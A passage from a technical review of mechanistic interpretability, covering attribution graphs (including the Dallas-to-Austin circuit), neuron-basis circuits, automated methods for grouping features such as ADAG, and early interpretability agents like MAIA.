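The software keeps the most influential nodes until they account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then prunes the edges between them with a threshold of 98%. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. Ameisen and colleagues say they chose these thresholds arbitrarily, by hand. The table shows how the node threshold affects the graph for a prompt in which the model completes an acronym. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes the graph still accounts for. It is unrelated to the completeness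 test that Wang and colleagues ran on IOI.

| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Many pruned graphs are larger than these, with hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

### What the reader does

The researcher opens the graph in an interactive viewer, which shows the texts that activate each feature most, the tokens it promotes or suppresses, and the features it connects to. She uses these to name the feature. Features in the early layers often respond to a particular word, and those in the late layers often promote one, so both are fairly easy to name. Features in the middle layers are more abstract and harder to name. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from machine-written labels but generally found human labels more reliable.

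The human labels contained mistakes too, which the team discovered when they studied addition. For sums of two numbers below 100, they could run all 10,000 problems and see when each feature was active. One feature responds to adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. The researchers had looked at ordinary example texts and thought it represented any sum ending in 5, because a 5 tended to come next. They report "numerous mistakes" of this sort. Few behaviours can be checked this way, and Ameisen and colleagues expect labelling to be much harder for something like refusal, where a model may have dozens of similar features.

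After naming the features, the researcher groups those that do the same job into supernodes. In one example, the model has to complete the acronym for "National Digital Analytics Group", and three features in the graph respond to "Digital" in different spellings and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters here, so the researcher groups the three into one supernode. On another prompt, it might make sense to keep them separate. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic clustering, but no method produced all the groupings they needed.

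Finally, the analyst picks out the paths that seem to explain the output and draws a simplified diagram, which leaves out a lot. In arithmetic prompts, for example, the researchers usually omitted features that merely detect that the text is about maths, although the model needs them. They deliberately did not measure how much of the behaviour these diagrams account for, so the diagrams people read lack even the imperfect faithfulness scores that circuits from ACDC and EAP-IG have.

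### From Dallas to Austin

The best-known graph comes from a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), in which Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would reason from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. The model might have done the same, or it might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence in its training data.

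The researchers traced the graph back from "Austin", read the features and grouped them. Although the prompt never mentions Texas, a group of Texas features was active. One of them responds mainly to text about the state's law and government, but that narrower focus doesn't matter for this question. In the finished diagram, two main routes promote "say Austin": one runs from "Dallas" features through "Texas" features, and the other from features for the word "capital" through "say a capital". The graph also connects Dallas directly to Austin, so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the two-step route. In the late layers, the researchers found a feature that makes "Austin" less likely. They suspect that such features regulate the model's confidence but aren't sure. The negative name movers in the IOI circuit are similar.

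To test the diagram, Lindsey and colleagues set one group of features at a time in the original model to a negative multiple of the group's normal activation. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but barely affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

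The researchers then replaced the intermediate step. They made a second graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found the features for California. Back on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked with places that aren't US states, but some needed a stronger intervention.

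### How much the steering proves

Lindsey and colleagues settled on their labels and groups before they measured the effects of steering, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results. They had more freedom in choosing how to steer. Ameisen and colleagues explain that they chose the steering strengths by trial and error, often because setting a feature to zero changed too little, and that they usually reported the range of layers with the largest effect.

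Some of the results were also close to certain in advance, because with attention frozen, the direct effect of one feature on another is nearly the same linear calculation that produced the edge. The real test is whether the effect reaches later features and the output. The drop in "Texas" after suppressing "Dallas" may therefore be weak evidence, while the change in output from "Austin" to "Sacramento" is much stronger. Lindsey and colleagues also treat effects on the output as their most important evidence.

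A broader check gave mixed results. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in the graph in turn and compared the effect on later features with the influence the graph predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72. They also made the same changes inside the original model and the corrected replacement model. One layer later, the two models had shifted in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical. The differences grew considerably over more layers. A claim that one feature drives another a few layers up is therefore better supported than an explanation that runs through the whole model.

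### Cost and yield

Lindsey and colleagues write that a trained reader can spot key mechanisms in a graph in under ten minutes and that the overall picture is usually clear within one to two hours, with validation taking longer. These times are for graphs on which the method works. They estimate that graphs gave "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this is hard to quantify precisely. If an unsuccessful graph takes as long to read as a successful one, a success rate of one quarter means four to eight hours of reading per insight. The one-quarter estimate is the developers' impression of their own tool, and they do not define "satisfying". They also say that the published examples are successes and a biased sample.

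Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder for Gemma 2, an open model from Google, takes about 210 hours on one H100 GPU for the two-billion-parameter version and about 3,800 hours for the nine-billion-parameter version. Once trained, the transcoder can be reused for any number of prompts.

An attribution graph can reveal a mechanism that nobody was looking for. Lindsey and colleagues studied how the model finishes a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. They had expected it to find a rhyme only when it reached the end of that line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature at the line break, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They found such planning features in about half the poems they examined. An ACDC search would have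 been unlikely to uncover this, since someone would first have had to suspect planning and write prompts that bring it out.

The method misses mechanisms that work by keeping a feature switched off, because the graph contains only active features. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are on by default, and familiar names suppress them. To find these features, the researchers compared prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about "Michael Batkin", an invented person. Someone still has to think of the right pair of prompts to find this kind of mechanism.

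### Graphs outside Anthropic

Attribution graphs became much easier to make in 2025, when *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski et al., 2025) presented an open-source library for producing them. Michael Hanna, who had earlier co-developed EAP-IG, wrote the library with Mateusz Piotrowski during a fellowship at Anthropic. According to its PyPI page, the library computes a graph, displays it for annotation, and lets the user set features to chosen values to see how the output changes. Anthropic also published graphs it had not yet analysed and invited others to look for circuits in them. Users still had to name and group the features themselves.

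In August 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode reviewed the results so far in *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen et al.). They counted more than 7,000 graphs made on Neuronpedia alone. Several groups had rebuilt the method and reproduced many of the original findings. On a version of the Dallas prompt, the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 also both activated Texas features before "say Austin" and had shortcuts. That month, Neuronpedia added steering to its graph viewer, so users could test their reading of a graph there (Lin 2025, *Interpretability Orgs, Assemble!*).

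In one replication, Goodfire made an attribution graph for Greater-Than, the task on which ACDC had its best-known success. The graph, for GPT-2 on "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", included features that contribute to the right answer, but the account differed from the hand-traced one. Some features were active only when the starting year ended in a number near 11, and these promoted larger numbers and suppressed smaller ones. Others promoted large numbers whatever the year. One promoted even numbers after an odd year, which doesn't help with the task. Goodfire's researchers think the narrow features probably arise because transcoder training rewards sparse activity. They suggest that graphs for many different years might show a more general circuit.

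Addition raises a similar problem. Other researchers had found evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them with something like trigonometry. Attribution graphs of the same task contain features that act like entries in a lookup table. According to the review, this is because transcoders learn to preserve information but not its geometry, and can "shatter" a structure like the helix into separate pieces. The choice of unit thus affects which algorithm the reader describes.

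The review also calls attribution graphs "execution traces". A graph can show how the model adds 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general. Combining graphs is difficult because the features are often too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but found none. To claim that the model uses the same mechanism on two prompts, a person has to decide that different features play the same role.

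Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues end by asking whether grouping nodes, finding key pathways and testing circuits could become "more systematic or even automated", and how well language models can interpret a graph. Later projects tried automatic grouping and agents that query graphs on their own.

### Neurons in place of learned features

Researchers train transcoders because they believe single neurons are too muddled to be useful. Ameisen and colleagues had compared their features with neurons, after switching off weakly active neurons, and the neurons did worse on every measure. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, object that the simplest comparison would have been to run the same gradient-based tracing on the neurons as they are.

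Arora and colleagues tested neurons on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, using four kinds of sentence such as "The secretaries near the cars". Previous studies had used the entries of an MLP layer's output vector, each of which mixes contributions from all the neurons in the layer. Arora and colleagues used the neurons' activations instead, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller, though still somewhat larger than circuits of sparse-autoencoder features. Replacing integrated gradients with RelP removed the remaining difference in size. About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness, and without them the behaviour almost disappeared. Arora and colleagues also report that RelP scored best among attribution methods on the MIB benchmark, so the evidence for RelP no longer rests mainly on its agreement with patching on IOI.

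Neuron circuits can be as small as circuits of learned features, at least on this one simple grammar task, but the result doesn't show that the neurons are as easy to understand. The measured comparison is with sparse autoencoders, while the main evidence for cross-layer transcoders is a repeat of the Dallas example.

On that prompt, automatic tracing returned 257 neurons, each with a description written by another system. The researchers picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: capital, state, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". Some of the descriptions fit their group only loosely. One neuron in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group has a description about words ending in "un". The groups match those that Lindsey and colleagues found in a different model with different units, but the match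 is not independent confirmation, because the researchers were trying to reproduce a published case and kept only the neurons they picked by hand, fewer than a tenth of the total.

The steering results are stronger evidence. Changing the activations of five of the six groups changed the model's top answer as expected, with "state" the only exception. On most of 50 questions similar to the Dallas prompt, changing the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

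Building the graph without a transcoder avoids having to train one and eliminates the error terms, but someone still has to read the graph. Arora and colleagues write that a reasonably comprehensive circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that researchers need principled ways to group neurons and better automatic descriptions. The same team built ADAG to provide both.

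## Machine and human groupings of the same graphs

Readers of an attribution graph spend much of their time deciding which nodes do the same job, and three projects have automated this step. ADAG (Arora et al., April 2026) clusters neurons by the words they depend on and the outputs they promote. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) uses a language model to sort short descriptions of the features. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) groups features that respond similarly to several variants of a prompt. All three studied questions like the one about Dallas, and each compared part of its output with human work.

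### What makes a good group

People had grouped features that seemed to play a similar role, but nobody had spelled out what that means in terms a program could use. In ADAG, Arora and colleagues propose three criteria, each with a measure:

- Features in a group should play similar roles on the prompts under study. The silhouette score compares how close each feature is to its own group with how close it is to the nearest other group. It runs from −1 to 1, and a score near 0 means that the groups blur into each other.
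- Groups should not differ too much in size, because one giant group would tell the reader nothing. The measure is the standard deviation of the group sizes divided by their mean.
- A group should not mix features that push the output in opposite directions. If one neuron raises the logit of "Austin" and another lowers it, steering them together partly cancels out. The measure is the share of pairs within groups whose effects on the outputs all have opposite signs.

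The size criterion is for the reader's convenience, since a model's steps need not involve similar numbers of neurons. The other two criteria are closer to what people mean by a shared role. Still, groups could do well on all three without corresponding to the steps of the computation.

Patel and colleagues wrote their grouping criteria as instructions for a language model. Groups should help explain why the model under study chose one output over another. Features that respond to a concept must be kept separate from features that promote the word for it, so "Texas" and "say Texas" are different groups. How finely to divide the features depends on the prompt. For the Dallas question, features for the surrounding Southern states might share one group while Texas has its own. Leaving a feature ungrouped does not count as a failure under these instructions, whereas ADAG assigns every neuron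 in the graph to a cluster.

Birardi and Paulo sort features into four roles adapted from published case studies. Some detect one word, and others respond to a family of related words. "Say X" features fire on small words such as "is" just before the word they promote. Relationship features respond weakly to many words in a sentence and seem to encode something like containment.

### What the software knows about a feature

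Features are usually named from the texts that activate them most and the tokens they promote directly. Arora and colleagues argue that this evidence has a "locality bias" because it describes a feature only at the position where it fires. For instance, a neuron that fires on "Dallas" might matter because attention heads carry its output to the end of the sentence, where it raises the logit of "Austin". The tokens it promotes at its own position need not include "Austin".

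To find out how common this is, the researchers picked 128 neurons at random from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B and traced their strongest activations back to the input. The eight preceding tokens explained the activations well only in the first three layers. The researchers also looked for the neuron in each layer that contributed most to the next token. In the earliest layer, more than half of these neurons were at positions before the one where the model makes its prediction.

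ADAG therefore gives each neuron an attribution profile, which consists of two lists of numbers per prompt. The input attribution records how much of the neuron's activation m comes from each token x_i, and the output contribution records how much the neuron adds to each likely next token's logit y_j:

input attribution to token i = x_i · ∂m/∂x_i

output contribution to token j = m · ∂y_j/∂m

The gradients come from RelP, which also builds the graph. They run through the whole model, so the profile covers effects at any distance.

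Birardi and Paulo gather evidence about each feature by changing the prompt. A language model picks out the main concepts in the original sentence and writes four or five similarly worded probe prompts about them. The software then records where each feature peaks on each probe. It classes one layer 20 feature as "say capital". On a probe that ends "for a state is the capital city", this feature reaches about 63 on "the", immediately before "capital". On the original prompt, "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it has only a weak peak of 3.6 on "is", so a reader who saw only that prompt might take it for a detector of that word. The "say capital" label may be slightly off, since the feature also fires on the "is" before "Austin" in another probe and might promote the names of capitals too.

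Patel and colleagues use the ordinary evidence to label features. For each transcoder feature in a graph of Gemma 2 2B, they give GPT-5 mini, a small commercial OpenAI model, five texts that activate the feature and the tokens it most promotes and suppresses. They also include the prompt, which the model may use only to resolve ambiguities. The model then writes a label of up to five words and a brief elaboration. This method is cheap, but its labels have the locality bias that ADAG is meant to remove.

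### How the groups form

To decide whether two neurons belong together, ADAG compares their input attributions and their output contributions separately. Each comparison uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. Negative values become 0. If a is the result for inputs and b the result for outputs, the similarity of the pair is the harmonic mean,

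s = 2ab / (a + b),

which is high only when both a and b are high.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the attributions to "capital", "state" and "Dallas" are (0, 3, 4) for neuron A and (0, 4, 3) for neuron B. Both vectors have length 5, so the input similarity is a = (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96. The contributions to "Austin" and "Texas" are (3, 4) for A and (5, 0) for B, so the output similarity is b = 15 / 25 = 0.60. The combined similarity is 2 × 0.96 × 0.60 / 1.56, or about 0.74. A third neuron, C, has the same attributions as B but lowers the logit of "Austin", with contributions of (−5, 0). Its output similarity to A is −0.60, which is set to 0, so the pair scores 0. An ordinary average of 0.96 and −0.60 would have given 0.18, and A and C might have been grouped together.

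ADAG averages these scores over all the prompts on which both neurons appear in the graph. The result is a table S with a score for every pair, and spectral clustering turns this table into groups. One can think of S as a network in which similar neurons have strong links. If D holds each neuron's total link strength on its diagonal, the method computes

L = I − D^(−1/2) S D^(−1/2)

and takes the eigenvectors of L with the k smallest eigenvalues. These serve as new coordinates, in which strongly linked neurons lie close together, and a standard clustering algorithm (k-means) divides the neurons into k groups. Dividing by link strength keeps the groups from becoming very uneven.

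Arora and colleagues compared several versions on a set of questions about state capitals. Some of their results with 64 groups are shown below. Lower is better for size variation and opposed pairs, and higher is better for the silhouette score.

| Method | Size variation | Silhouette score | Opposed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic mean, normalised (the one ADAG uses) | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.0% |
| Ordinary mean, normalised | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.5% |
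| Harmonic mean, not normalised | 3.05 | 0.20 | 11.7% |
| Ordinary mean, not normalised | 2.04 | 0.27 | 5.2% |
| K-means on the joined profiles | 4.16 | 0.02 | 10.3% |

ADAG's version avoids opposed pairs and has the most even groups, but its silhouette score of 0.19 is low in absolute terms, so many neurons are nearly as close to another group as to their own. A method with much more uneven groups had the highest silhouette score. No method was best on every criterion, so the researchers had to decide which mattered most.

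The Patel pipeline does the sorting in natural language. GPT-5 mini again performs every phase, and in each one it receives the prompt and the three most likely next tokens.

1. It reads the descriptions of the 50 most influential features, proposes groups, names them and assigns the features, leaving out irrelevant ones.
2. It receives the remaining features in batches of 50 and puts each one into an existing group or leaves it ungrouped. It may add a group, but the instructions say this should be rare.
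3. It reviews the whole set, merges groups that mean the same thing, drops irrelevant ones and moves misplaced features.

Birardi and Paulo use fixed rules instead. If a feature peaks on the same word in at least 80% of the probes and on no other word, it is a detector for that word. If it peaks mainly on small grammatical words and is in layer 7 or later, it is a "say X" feature, and the software names it after the content word it finds within seven tokens in either direction. Features with the same role and name form a supernode. A researcher who disagrees with an assignment can see which threshold produced it and adjust that threshold, which is harder to do when the groups come from clustering or a language model's judgement.

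All three methods use few resources compared with the hour or two a person spends on a graph. Patel and colleagues paid about five cents for a graph of 40 to 80 features and about 60 cents for one of around 585. Probe prompting takes 14 to 24 minutes per prompt on a single modest GPU. ADAG built graphs for 10,000 addition problems in about six hours on four GPUs.

### Comparisons with human annotators

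Arora and colleagues took eight groups that people had already made for the Dallas circuit and had an expert and ADAG describe each one from the same examples. They scored the descriptions by correlation, as Bills and colleagues did, but their simulator predicts the group's attribution profile instead of its activations.

On inputs, the expert's descriptions averaged 0.779 and the machine's 0.774, with each scoring higher on four of the eight groups. On outputs, the expert's descriptions averaged 0.648 and the machine's 0.812. Scores differed widely between groups. On inputs for the "Dallas" group, the machine scored 0.941 and the expert 0.784, while on inputs for "say Austin", the machine scored 0.437 and the expert 0.665.

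Several features of this comparison favour the machine. It included only one expert. For each group, ADAG wrote 20 candidate descriptions and kept the highest-scoring one, and the comparison used that same score. Arora and colleagues found that going from five candidates to 20 raised scores substantially, so an expert allowed to keep the best of 20 attempts would probably have done better too. The scorer was also a language model. On outputs, where the machine had its clear lead, Claude Haiku 4.5 both wrote the machine's descriptions and made the predictions. A description that helps a model predict numbers may not help a person understand the circuit.

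Patel and colleagues instead tested the groups, using 15 graphs of Gemma 2 2B that people had annotated for the circuit-tracer library. The prompts included "Mexico:peso :: Europe:", "3 + 5 =" and a sentence about Michael Jordan's sport in English, French and Spanish. The same software described every group, whether a person or a machine had made it, so the names people had chosen did not affect the test.

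They then gave GPT-5 mini two quizzes about each group. For feature detection, it received the group's description and ten feature descriptions, and had to pick the one that came from the group. For text detection, it received ten texts and had to pick the five that activate features in the group. Guessing would score 10% on feature detection and 50% on text detection.

| Grouping | Features per group | Feature detection | Text detection |
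|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.9 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Machine, 50 most influential features | 4.0 | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Machine, 100 most influential features | 7.1 | 83.1% | 82.1% |
| Machine, whole graph | 26.4 | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random | – | 22.1% | 54.7% |

At comparable group sizes, the machine scored well above people on feature detection and about the same on text detection. Feature detection favors the machine, though, because that quiz uses the same descriptions the machine sorted. If a description is wrong, the machine puts the feature in a group that fits the wrong description, and this counts as a success. A person who noticed the error and grouped the feature by its position or connections would lose points. Text detection, where the machine had no advantage, does check the groups against raw texts.

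The 93.4% for whole graphs is probably also partly due to the quiz's wrong answers being easier to rule out. They come from features that the annotator left ungrouped, and once the software has sorted the entire graph, few of these features are closely related to a group.

Patel and colleagues repeated the quizzes with two other models as judges. With Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, the human groups scored 58.3% on feature detection, compared with 84.9% for the machine groups. On text detection, the human groups scored 72.0% and the machine groups 70.9%. This makes it unlikely that GPT-5 mini simply favoured its own groups. However, the descriptions stayed the same, so the problem with them remains.

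The machine and human groups often agree but sometimes differ in how general they are. Two of the prompts ask for the season after spring, one in French and one in Spanish. For one of them, the machine made a group called "say summer", while people made a broader group for seasons and times of year. For the prompt "Mexico:Spanish :: US:", the machine separated countries, nationalities and languages, while people merged them into broader groups. Neither grouping is wrong, and which is more useful depends on what the reader wants to explain.

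On graphs of questions about capitals, the same pipeline grouped 60.2% of the transcoder features but only 21.6% of the neurons. For a question about the capital of the state containing Burlington, it found a "Vermont" group among the transcoder features but none among the neurons. Patel and colleagues conclude that many neurons have no clean concept. However, they described the neurons using the texts that activate them most, which Arora and colleagues consider inadequate evidence. The pipeline might have grouped more neurons if it had used attribution profiles, but nobody has yet run that comparison on the same graphs.

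### How much of the graph the groups cover

For the Dallas prompt, Birardi and Paulo compared their result with a human annotation on Neuronpedia using two scores. Replacement is the share of the input tokens' influence on the output that flows through grouped features. Completeness is defined as it was for pruned graphs, except that only input from grouped features counts. The software scored 0.53 for replacement and 0.83 for completeness, compared with 0.30 and 0.70 for the human annotation.

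The software put 458 of the graph's 1,182 features into eight groups, whereas the human annotator pinned 21 features in five groups. The software's higher coverage is hardly surprising, since it used more than 20 times as many features. One could also credit the human for reaching a completeness of 0.70 with only 21. Coverage also depends only on which features are included across all the groups, so shuffling the 458 features among the eight groups would make the groups meaningless without changing either score.

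### Steering the groups

A better test is to change a group's activation and see whether the output changes as the group's label suggests. On the Dallas question, Llama 3.1 8B gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Arora and colleagues set ADAG's groups to zero one at a time. Without the group "Dallas Texas", the probability of "Austin" fell to 52.7%, and "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%. Without "capital city first token", the model gave "Texas" a probability of 93.4%, as would be expected if it still identified the state but no longer retrieved the capital. Removing "not[southern capitals]", a group that suppresses answers, raised "Austin" to 98.4%.

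These results agree with what the team found by hand in its earlier study of neurons. Most of the other groups had little effect, and 22 of the 25 groups in the published results for this prompt left "Austin" at 94% or higher. Some have labels such as "Hawaii Hilo" and "Iowa Cedar Rapids", which have no obvious connection to a question about Dallas. Arora and colleagues also used ADAG to find groups of neurons that affect how often a model gives harmful medical advice.

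The labels are less reliable than the groups. ADAG generates descriptions of each group's inputs and outputs, and Claude Opus 4.6 then shortens them to one to three words. The paper's appendix lists the same groups twice, and many of the labels differ between the two lists. Group 13 is "Oklahoma Tulsa" in one list and "Ohio Oklahoma" in the other, and group 39 is labeled both "small state names" and "Delaware Wyoming". The full description of inputs for the group labeled "Dallas Texas" mentions Dallas, but also "hard drinks" and Virginia Beach.

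In a larger model, Qwen3 32B, one group's label was too narrow. Removing the group, called "Sacramento S-capitals", on the Dallas prompt cut the probability of "Austin" from nearly 100% to 1.0%. Arora and colleagues describe it in the text as a broad group for capitals, which fits the experiment much better than the label does. ADAG had found an important group, but a person had to look at the steering results to see what it did.

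Patel and colleagues wrote 100 questions about the capital of the state or country containing a given city, and checked whether the pipeline formed a group for the intermediate step, that state or country. It did so for 97. In two of the other graphs, the pipeline had missed relevant features, and in the third there were none to find. GPT-5 mini sees the prompt while it sorts features, so it can presumably infer which group to expect, such as Texas for a question about Dallas, although it is instructed to take names from the feature descriptions and not from the prompt. Steering provides some evidence that the groups are real. Setting them to zero lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling them raised it, including on questions that the model under study had got wrong.

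Birardi first described an early version of probe prompting in *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, where the only evidence was graph scores and consistency across prompts. Birardi stated medium confidence for short factual prompts on a small model and low confidence for larger models or long chains of reasoning. The 2026 paper adds tens of thousands of interventions in which the software suppresses the groups for one answer and amplifies those for another. In one example, the prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Fort Wayne. When the software suppresses the Indiana groups and amplifies the Minnesota groups, the model answers "St", the start of "St. Paul", instead of "Indianapolis".

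Only the Dallas graph had a human annotation, so every comparison of human and software groups started from one of the other 49 states and used Austin as the new answer. The software's Dallas groups produced the swap for 40 states and the human ones for 38. The software made the groups for the other 49 states in both conditions. Random features never produced the swap, and the most influential features, chosen without regard to labels, produced it for six states.

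The software also did better than both controls on swaps among all 50 states and on three other kinds of question.

| Question | Pairs | Labelled groups | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a state | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Author of a book character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founder of a product's company | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First name of a painter | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

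Each success rate counts the best result from several combinations of groups and several steering strengths. The random features went through the same search over strengths, so the search alone can't explain the gap. The experiment shows that the labels pick out features with a specific effect. It is weaker evidence about how the model normally reaches the answer, because the software may amplify the "say Austin" group. Features that promote "Austin" will make the model more likely to say "Austin" whether or not it normally uses Texas as an intermediate step.

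In three of the four kinds of question, random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled groups did, but without steering the model to any particular replacement. A drop in the right answer after an ablation is therefore poor evidence that a label is correct, including in the other two projects. A specific change, such as "Texas" replacing "Austin", is stronger evidence.

### Addition

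Questions about capitals suit these methods because every step corresponds to a word, which is not the case for addition. Lindsey and colleagues had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers along parallel paths, one for the exact last digit and one for the rough size of the sum. Patel and colleagues ran their pipeline on about 200 addition problems to see whether it would reveal anything similar in Gemma 2 2B.

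The groups had names like "plus sign", "digit tokens" and "year digits". A language model sorted all 1,885 group names into categories and found that 65% referred to symbols in the text, 29% referred to saying a number, and only 12 names, about 1%, described any arithmetic mechanism. The groups still did well on the quizzes. On 20 of these graphs, feature detection was 87%, close to the score on the human-annotated prompts, and text detection was 70%.

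Patel and colleagues rightly conclude from this that such scores measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it reveals how the model works. All the features in a "plus sign" group may respond to plus signs, but that doesn't explain how the model gets from 60 + 90 to 150. The good scores on the 15 human-annotated graphs have the same limitation, since they would have been about as good if those groups had also missed the mechanism.

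Part of the problem is probably the evidence GPT-5 mini was given, rather than how it sorted the features. It had only five ordinary texts per feature, and such texts had also misled the people who labelled addition features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. It had no information about a feature's layer, position in the prompt or connections to other features, and it did not work backwards from the output as human readers often do. Patel and colleagues list all of these as gaps to fill.

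ADAG had better evidence, because Arora and colleagues gave it profiles from Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 problems. Its labels do mention sums, with groups such as "sums near 42" and "correct even sums". This fits earlier research that found the model adds by combining many rough rules. But the labels are unreliable here too. A plot of activity in the "sums near 42" group shows that it responds to sums around 40 and also around 140. On the problem 18 + 24, setting that group to zero left the probability of "42" at 93.8%. Removing a group labeled "first operand 86" had a larger effect and left it at 81.6%, although 86 does not occur in the problem.

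Setting any single group to zero or doubling it did not change the model's answer to 18 + 24. The groups may not match the parts of the real mechanism. Or they may be right, but with so many overlapping rules, the others compensate when one is lost, as the backup heads did in the IOI circuit. Distinguishing these explanations would require steering several groups together, and someone would need a hypothesis about which ones.

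### Choices built into the software

Arora and colleagues write that ADAG reproduced the Dallas analysis "without any human needed in the loop at all". Nobody had to do the laborious work of reading or sorting neurons, but the team chose the number of groups by hand: 64 for capitals, 20 for medical advice and 256 for addition. This number largely determines what the reader will see. For questions about cities in many states, 64 groups are enough for some to cover a single state, such as "Hawaii Hilo". The 16 groups that the team used only to compare clustering methods would be too few for that.

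Going from 16 to 64 groups improved the silhouette score from 0.07 to 0.19 but made the group sizes slightly less even, so the measures don't determine how many groups to use. Someone who already knows the Dallas circuit can tell whether a given number splits it sensibly, but it is unclear how to choose the number for a circuit that nobody has studied.

Birardi and Paulo tuned their thresholds on a few pilot circuits and did not test how much the groups would change with slightly different values. They also decided in advance that each question has an input, an intermediate step and an answer, and the swaps depend on this division.

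The Patel pipeline encodes human judgement in several pages of instructions. One rule for the first phase forbids groups for grammatical patterns "under any circumstances" and gives "say 'is'" as an example. Such groups would be clutter for questions about capitals, but three of the 15 human-annotated prompts are about grammar. On "The girl that the teacher sees", the model has to continue with "is" and not "are", so a reader would want to see the features that promote "is". The instructions shared by all phases contradict the stricter rule by allowing an exception when the prompt is about grammar. The main scores are averages over all 15 graphs, so it is hard to tell how the contradiction affected GPT-5 mini's groupings.

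## Agents asked to reproduce published human explanations

The programs that group features follow a fixed sequence of steps, so an odd result never leads to a new experiment. An interpretability agent, by contrast, is a language model that has tools for experimenting on another model and chooses which experiments to run. Researchers can test an agent by giving it a circuit that people have already explained and checking whether it reaches the same explanation. Agents do fairly well on this test, but a good score is surprisingly hard to interpret.

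### From labelling to experimenting

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced MAIA, an early interpretability agent that worked on image models. MAIA was built on GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that handles both text and images. Earlier systems labelled a neuron in a single pass from the pictures that activated it most. MAIA usually starts from such pictures, then writes short Python programs to test its guesses. These programs can generate new pictures, edit existing ones and measure how strongly the neuron responds. If a neuron seems to respond to bow ties, for example, MAIA can compare the neuron's responses to a bow tie on a child and one on a pet.

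Rott Shaham and colleagues compared MAIA with MILAN, a system that labels neurons in one pass, on 100 neurons from each of three image models. Human experts labelled a quarter of the neurons using the same tools as MAIA. MAIA's labels predicted the neurons' responses to new images better than MILAN's did, and often about as well as the experts' labels.

The researchers also built 85 artificial neurons with functions they had chosen. Human judges saw two labels for a neuron and picked the one closer to its true function. They preferred MAIA's label to the expert's 53% of the time. But they preferred the expert's label to MILAN's 83% of the time and MAIA's to MILAN's only 73% of the time, so MAIA's narrow lead over the experts is weak evidence that its labels are better.

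MAIA still needed human steering because it was prone to confirmation bias and drew conclusions from small samples. To partly correct for this, it could get descriptions of the pictures from a new instance of GPT-4V that had seen none of the earlier experiments. MAIA's design is still in use. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) presents a successor that writes code more freely and can reuse results from earlier experiments, and *AnyBottle* (2026) uses a MAIA agent to label visual concepts.

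Tan (2025) argued in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* that by late 2025 the main difficulty had shifted from getting agents to run experiments to reviewing their work and deciding whether to trust it.

### Six published circuits

Haklay and colleagues examined this problem in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (March 2026). They built a research agent on Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from 2025, and tested it on six circuits from the literature. People had already localised the components, so the agent only had to explain and group them.

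| Task | Model | What the model has to do | Components | Published groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | Name the recipient | 18 | 6 |
| IOI | Pythia-160M | Name the recipient | 14 | 7 |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 small | Give an end year later than the start year | 12 | 2 |
| Acronyms | GPT-2 small | Complete "The Chief Executive Officer -> CE" with "O" | 8 | 3 |
| Coloured objects | GPT-2 XL | Recall the colour of one of several objects | 27 | 3 |
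| Entity tracking | LLaMA-7B | Recall which object is in a given box | 61 | 4 |

The IOI circuit has 18 heads here instead of 26 because the list leaves out the eight backup name movers. In entity tracking, one head belongs to three of the published groups.

The agent studies one component at a time:

1. It receives the component's layer and number, example prompts, the token position to examine and some initial measurements.
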